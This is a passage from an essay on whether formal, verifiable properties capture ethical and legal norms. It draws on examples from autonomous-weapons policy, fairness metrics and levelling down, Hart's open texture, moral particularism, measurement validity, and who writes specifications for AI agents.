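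American policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would make it more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and the weapon would have to keep records of how it selected targets. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

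Engineers could turn several of these requirements into formal properties. For example, "operators can stop the weapon" might become "after a stop command arrives, the weapon does not start a new attack". They would also need evidence that the command reaches the weapon when an enemy is jamming the radio. The draft's general requirement to comply with international law, however, contains all the evaluative terms that the convoy example left unresolved.

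The committee's text isn't law, and it also urges the Pentagon to use these technologies as much as it can. In June, President Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it. The Senate draft would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

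## Testing whether a property still expresses the norm

No proof can show that a formula expresses a norm, because the norm has no formal version to compare it with. People can still test the match much as they test software, by looking for cases where it fails. Five questions would have found many of the failures described so far:

1. Can a system satisfy the property and plainly break the norm? The hiring program that never reads ethnicity satisfies the non-use property, yet it hires minority applicants at less than half the rate of everyone else.
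2. Can a system fail the property and plainly comply with the norm? A breast cancer screening programme that invites far more women than men fails demographic parity, but hardly anyone would call it discriminatory.
3. Is the property vacuously true, as non-use is for any software that doesn't read the attribute?
4. Which choices does the property depend on, and who made them?
5. Did someone replace an evaluative term with a number? When a limit of five expected deaths replaced "excessive" in the convoy example, military advantage dropped out of the comparison.

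The first two questions work only with clear cases. If informed people disagree about whether a system breaks the norm, the norm probably has several readings, and the writer has to state which one the property is meant to express.

For the fourth question, it helps to write the choices down. Some examples from earlier sections:

| Choice | Example | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | One group's selection rate must be at least 80% of another's | Four US federal agencies |
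| Similarity measure | Two people are similar if no feature differs by more than a set tolerance | The researchers who built the verifier |
| Population | Sex carries no information about education or working hours | The researchers who tested FairSquare |
| Causal graph | Race has no effect on a defendant's COMPAS score | The researchers who analysed COMPAS |
| Priorities | Protecting life comes before telling the truth | Drechsler and Plump |

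Only the 80% threshold came from a public body, and none of the choices came from the people the software makes decisions about.

### Equal rates that help nobody

Suppose an employer's software picks 40% of 1,000 male applicants and 20% of 1,000 female applicants for interview. The employer wants equal rates and can get them in several ways:

| Change | Men interviewed | Women interviewed | Who gains or loses |
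|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 200 | |
| Raise the women's rate | 400 | 400 | 200 women gain |
| Meet in the middle | 300 | 300 | 100 women gain, 100 men lose |
| Cut the men's rate | 200 | 200 | 200 men lose |

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls the last option *levelling down*. Demographic parity accepts any shared rate from 0% to 100%, so a verifier would issue the same certificate for all three changes.

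If the norm is that hiring should not put women at a disadvantage, the five questions show that equal interview rates don't fully express it. An employer can satisfy the property by cutting the men's rate, without interviewing any more women. An employer that interviews 400 men and 350 women fails exact parity, although it has done far more for women. An employer that interviews nobody passes if the property subtracts one rate from the other, and gets the undefined result 0/0 if it divides them. The property replaces "disadvantage" with a gap between two numbers and doesn't measure how well anyone fares.

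On the fourth question, someone chose parity, but often nobody chose the rate the groups would share. A classifier's decisions are less certain for some people than for others, and changing the least certain ones reduces accuracy the least. The most accurate way to close a gap that favors men is therefore to reject some borderline men and accept some borderline women. Mittelstadt and colleagues point to a 2017 proof that this strategy is optimal for a well-calibrated classifier. They also ran the introductory example from Fairlearn, a popular fairness toolkit, and for each of the three measures they enforced, it closed the gap partly by making results worse for the group that had been doing better. They cite a study of image recognition in which most fairness methods equalized true positive rates by lowering them for every group. Developers usually report only the size of the gap, which hides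 such losses.

In medicine, equalizing two groups' detection rates by lowering one of them can lead to deaths. Suppose a screening program flags 80% of the white patients and 60% of the Black patients who will develop lung cancer. Its developers raise the rate for Black patients to 70% but can't go higher without too many false alarms. They can then equalize the rates only by lowering the rate for white patients to 70%. The program would miss 100 more of every 1,000 future cancers among white patients, and no Black patient would benefit.

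Whether levelling down breaks the norm depends on the norm. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents share them. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), the Court counted unequal treatment itself as the injury, so a government could cure it by withdrawing a benefit from everyone. On that reading of equality, the employer that cuts the men's rate complies. Levelling down can even serve the disadvantaged group. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anybody while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents took this as support. Jackson and Benton County both chose a shared rate of 0%, so a test for demographic parity gives the same result for both.

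Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a different property, the *minimum rate constraint*:

Pr[selected | group *g*] ≥ *k* for every group *g*.

With *k* at 30%, the original software and the version that interviews 200 men and 200 women both fail. A version that interviews 400 men and 300 women passes. In a test on census data, this kind of partial levelling up kept more accuracy than ordinary demographic parity, but the reported results are for the training data.

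The new property also has weaknesses. The version with 400 men and 300 women passes even though its ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, and an employer that interviewed 90% of men and 30% of women would pass too. Adding a limit on the gap would fix this, but somebody still has to choose *k*. If the employer's budget allows only 600 interviews, women can gain places only if men lose them, and a minimum of 40% for both groups is impossible. Mittelstadt and colleagues would use equality measures as warning signs, not targets, which seems right for any property that fails the first question this badly.

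### Vehicles in the park

Some legal philosophers think that even carefully drafted rules can fail to match the norms they are meant to express. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of the 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, H. L. A. Hart argued that general rules have an *open texture*, meaning they give no definite answer in some cases. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers cars and buses, but it's unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule never thought about toy cars, so they never decided how much quiet to give up for children's play.

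If Hart is right, no formula can capture how a rule against vehicles in a park applies to toy cars, because that hasn't been settled yet. But a machine has to apply the rule one way or the other. If the engineers of an automatic gate defined a vehicle as a self-propelled machine heavier than 50 kilograms, the gate would stop ambulances and most electric wheelchairs but let in a swarm of noisy drones. Hart objects that freezing a definition in this way settles issues "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake.

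Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes the 1958 debate between Hart and Lon Fuller. Fuller insisted that a rule's wording alone never decides a case, even one that Hart considered clear. His counterexample was an army truck that local patriots want to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's hard to believe that the rule against vehicles was meant to keep it out.

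Engineers can respond by proving a property only for clear cases and sending the rest to a person. Legal systems do something similar. In Hart's example, a legislature requires companies to charge a "fair rate" and leaves a regulator to work out what that means in each industry. But someone would still have to write a formula for "clear", and Fuller's truck would probably count as a clear case of a vehicle. A system could also satisfy such a property vacuously by referring every case, so the specification needs a limit on referrals.

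Defenders of formalization can reply that human practice is vague too. Two park keepers told to be "reasonable" may treat the same toy car differently. This is a good argument against comparing formulas with an imaginary, perfectly consistent human, but a weaker defence of formulas in cases nobody foresaw. A keeper can consider what the rule is for, while the gate will keep stopping wheelchairs if its definition covers them, until somebody rewrites it.

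Hart also explains where fixed rules work well. The law bans killing with only a few exceptions, such as self-defence, because hardly anything else outweighs a death. It doesn't regulate careless driving with a similar list, because the right precautions vary too much. Stopping to look and listen is usually wise, but it may be wrong for a driver taking a bleeding man to hospital. An engineer can likewise write a formula when the exceptions are few and easy to describe.

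### Reasons that change from case to case

Moral particularists doubt that ethics can be reduced to principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) and earlier work that a fact can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, borrowing a book from a friend normally gives you a reason to return it to them. If you then learn that the friend stole it from a library, Dancy thinks that reason disappears, rather than being outweighed by the library's claim.

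This directly challenges systems that rank fixed concerns, because a ranking assumes that each concern always counts in the same direction. It's less of a problem for rules with defeaters, such as "Return what you borrow to the person who lent it, unless that person stole it", where the exception cancels the reason instead of outweighing it. The philosopher and logician John Horty develops this reply in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), using a logic in which some rules can switch others off. He concludes that the force of reasons can vary with context even if principles govern how it varies.

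Horty's logic can represent any exception that someone has thought of, but Dancy's deeper worry is that the exceptions never run out. How much this matters depends on the system. A robot that can only call for help and serve meals may need only a manageable list of exceptions, while an assistant that advises people on family disputes probably has too many to list.

### Fairness and its measures

Critics within computer science object more specifically to formulas for fairness. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, coined the term *formalism trap* for the assumption that a mathematical definition can capture the full meaning of a concept like fairness. They give three reasons why it can't:

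- Fairness is procedural. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, and firing the same person for another reason may be legal, although the result is identical.
- It depends on context. Wrongly passing a weak CV to the interview stage costs an employer a little time, while wrongly labelling a defendant dangerous can keep an innocent person in jail.
- People contest it, and its meaning shifts as laws and attitudes change. Fixing one definition in code takes a side in that argument.

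Selbst and colleagues want engineers to treat each mathematical definition of fairness as one group's answer to one problem, without concluding that they should give up mathematics. They mainly fear that a field will quietly redefine fairness as whatever its tools can compute and then declare the problem solved.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to look for the mismatch. They borrow from social science the distinction between a *construct*, such as intelligence or fairness, which nobody can observe directly, and the measure that stands in for it. One American health system used software to find the patients who most needed extra care, with predicted cost as the measure of need. Black patients had often had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients the software selected were Black. A verifier could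 have proved that the software always picked the patients with the highest predicted costs, but this would not have shown that it picked those who most needed care.

Justifying a measure requires several kinds of evidence. *Content validity* means that the measure covers everything that matters about the construct, and *convergent validity* means that it agrees with other measures people already trust. *Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people use the measure, and levelling down is a failure of this kind. Reliability matters as well. A respected New York teacher with 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teaching effectiveness one year and 96 the next. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' output, which is relevant to any certificate that relies on an automatic judge of bias.

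Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. A property may therefore match its norm only roughly, even when a certificate that the system satisfies the property has a tiny chance of error.

They also argue that disputes about fairness formulas are really disputes about values, and that the mathematics hides this from the people affected. Drechsler and Plump take almost the opposite view. In their view, two institutions can run the same reasoning program with different priorities, and anyone can compare those priorities, whereas values implicit in training data are much harder to inspect.

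The COMPAS dispute supports both views. The proof that equal error rates and equal predictive value conflict made it clear that courts have to choose between them. Years of vague talk about fair scores might not have shown this. But few defendants will read the proof, and none chose the measure. A formula exposes a disagreement only to people who can read it and know the alternatives, so developers who want credit for openness should also publish their choices in plain language.

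### Checking the procedure

Norms about decisions often concern how someone decides as well as what they decide. Consider the rule "every refusal carries a reason, and the applicant can appeal within 30 days". As a formal property, it might be:

for every refusal sent at time *t*: the message contains a reason, and the system accepts any appeal filed before *t* + 30 days.

This is much easier to check than most fairness properties because each violation is a single refusal that anyone can look up. An auditor needs the log of refusals and access to the appeals system, but no protected attributes, population model or causal graph.

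Applying the five questions shows that the property still has weaknesses. It checks only that the reason field contains some text, so a lender can attach "you did not meet our criteria" to every refusal. The lender can also have the same software reject each appeal a second later. It can avoid refusals by leaving applications pending indefinitely, which makes the property vacuously true unless the rule also sets a deadline for decisions. The choice of when the 30 days start also matters, because if they start when the letter is sent, an applicant whose letter takes five days to arrive has only 25 left.

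Engineers can tighten the property by requiring the stated reason for a refusal to be accurate. If a letter gives debts above 10,000 as the reason, an auditor can rerun the application with debts of 10,000 and everything else unchanged. If the software still refuses, the explanation was false or incomplete. This test is useful, but an accurate reason can still be a bad one. The Finnish bank could truthfully have told its customer that it would have approved a woman with the same details. That explanation would pass the test even though it describes what the Tribunal found unlawful.

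Statistics can partly reveal how a model reaches its decisions. Suppose software adds ten points to the scores of women with a degree and deducts ten from women without one. The two adjustments may cancel out, leaving men and women with equal selection rates. Ferrara describes a check for such cases that measures how much each input contributed to each person's result, then trains a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions. If the predictions are better than chance, the software treats the groups differently in some sense. But the hiring program that never reads ethnicity would also fail this check, since minority applicants lose more points for college rank. Whether that treatment is unfair depends on whether college rank is a good reason to reject someone.

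The procedure also includes people. A tool might recommend release for 60% of defendants in each of two groups. If a judge follows every recommendation for one group but detains one in six of the people recommended for release in the other, the release rates are 60% and 50%, yet the tool's certificate is still correct. Selbst and colleagues warn that a guarantee about a tool may not apply to the court that uses it, and they recommend checking a system that includes at least one human or institutional element. Here that would mean measuring the judge's decisions.

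### Who writes the specification

Dantas and colleagues argue in their 2026 survey of language-model agents that the people who write a specification decide what a system may do to everyone else. A specification based on a company's policies may protect the company at its customers' expense, while one based on regulations may lag behind the technology.

An airline might prove that its customer-service agent never issues a refund without an authorization code and never reveals another passenger's details. But if no rule requires the agent to tell passengers when they are entitled to a refund, it can pass every check while keeping silent about refunds, and passengers who had no part in writing the rules could lose money. Dantas and colleagues warn that a certificate creates an expectation of safety even when the specification leaves out something important, and they want developers to present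 the certificate as a partial guarantee.

Selbst and colleagues argue that researchers tend to hear from companies and other academics, and rarely from the people their systems judge, so they unintentionally favour some groups' concerns.

Even when a language model writes the property, someone still has to decide what the requirement means. In studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, translations of English requirements into temporal logic had the right meaning between 44% and 86% of the time, depending on how the ambiguities were resolved. Resolving those ambiguities is a policy decision, even if it looks like clerical work.

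Dantas and colleagues propose public libraries of specifications, with named authors and version numbers. A passengers' group could then notice the missing refund rule and see who last edited the list. The airline wouldn't have to add the rule, though, so passengers would still need a regulator, a court or a seat on the committee that approves changes.

Engineers can also formalize part of this arrangement. Drechsler and Plump, who want to build ethical properties into a model's training, suggest a strict rule that only authenticated "teachers" may change the priorities. A verifier could prove that nobody else had changed the priorities, but the developer would still have picked the teachers.
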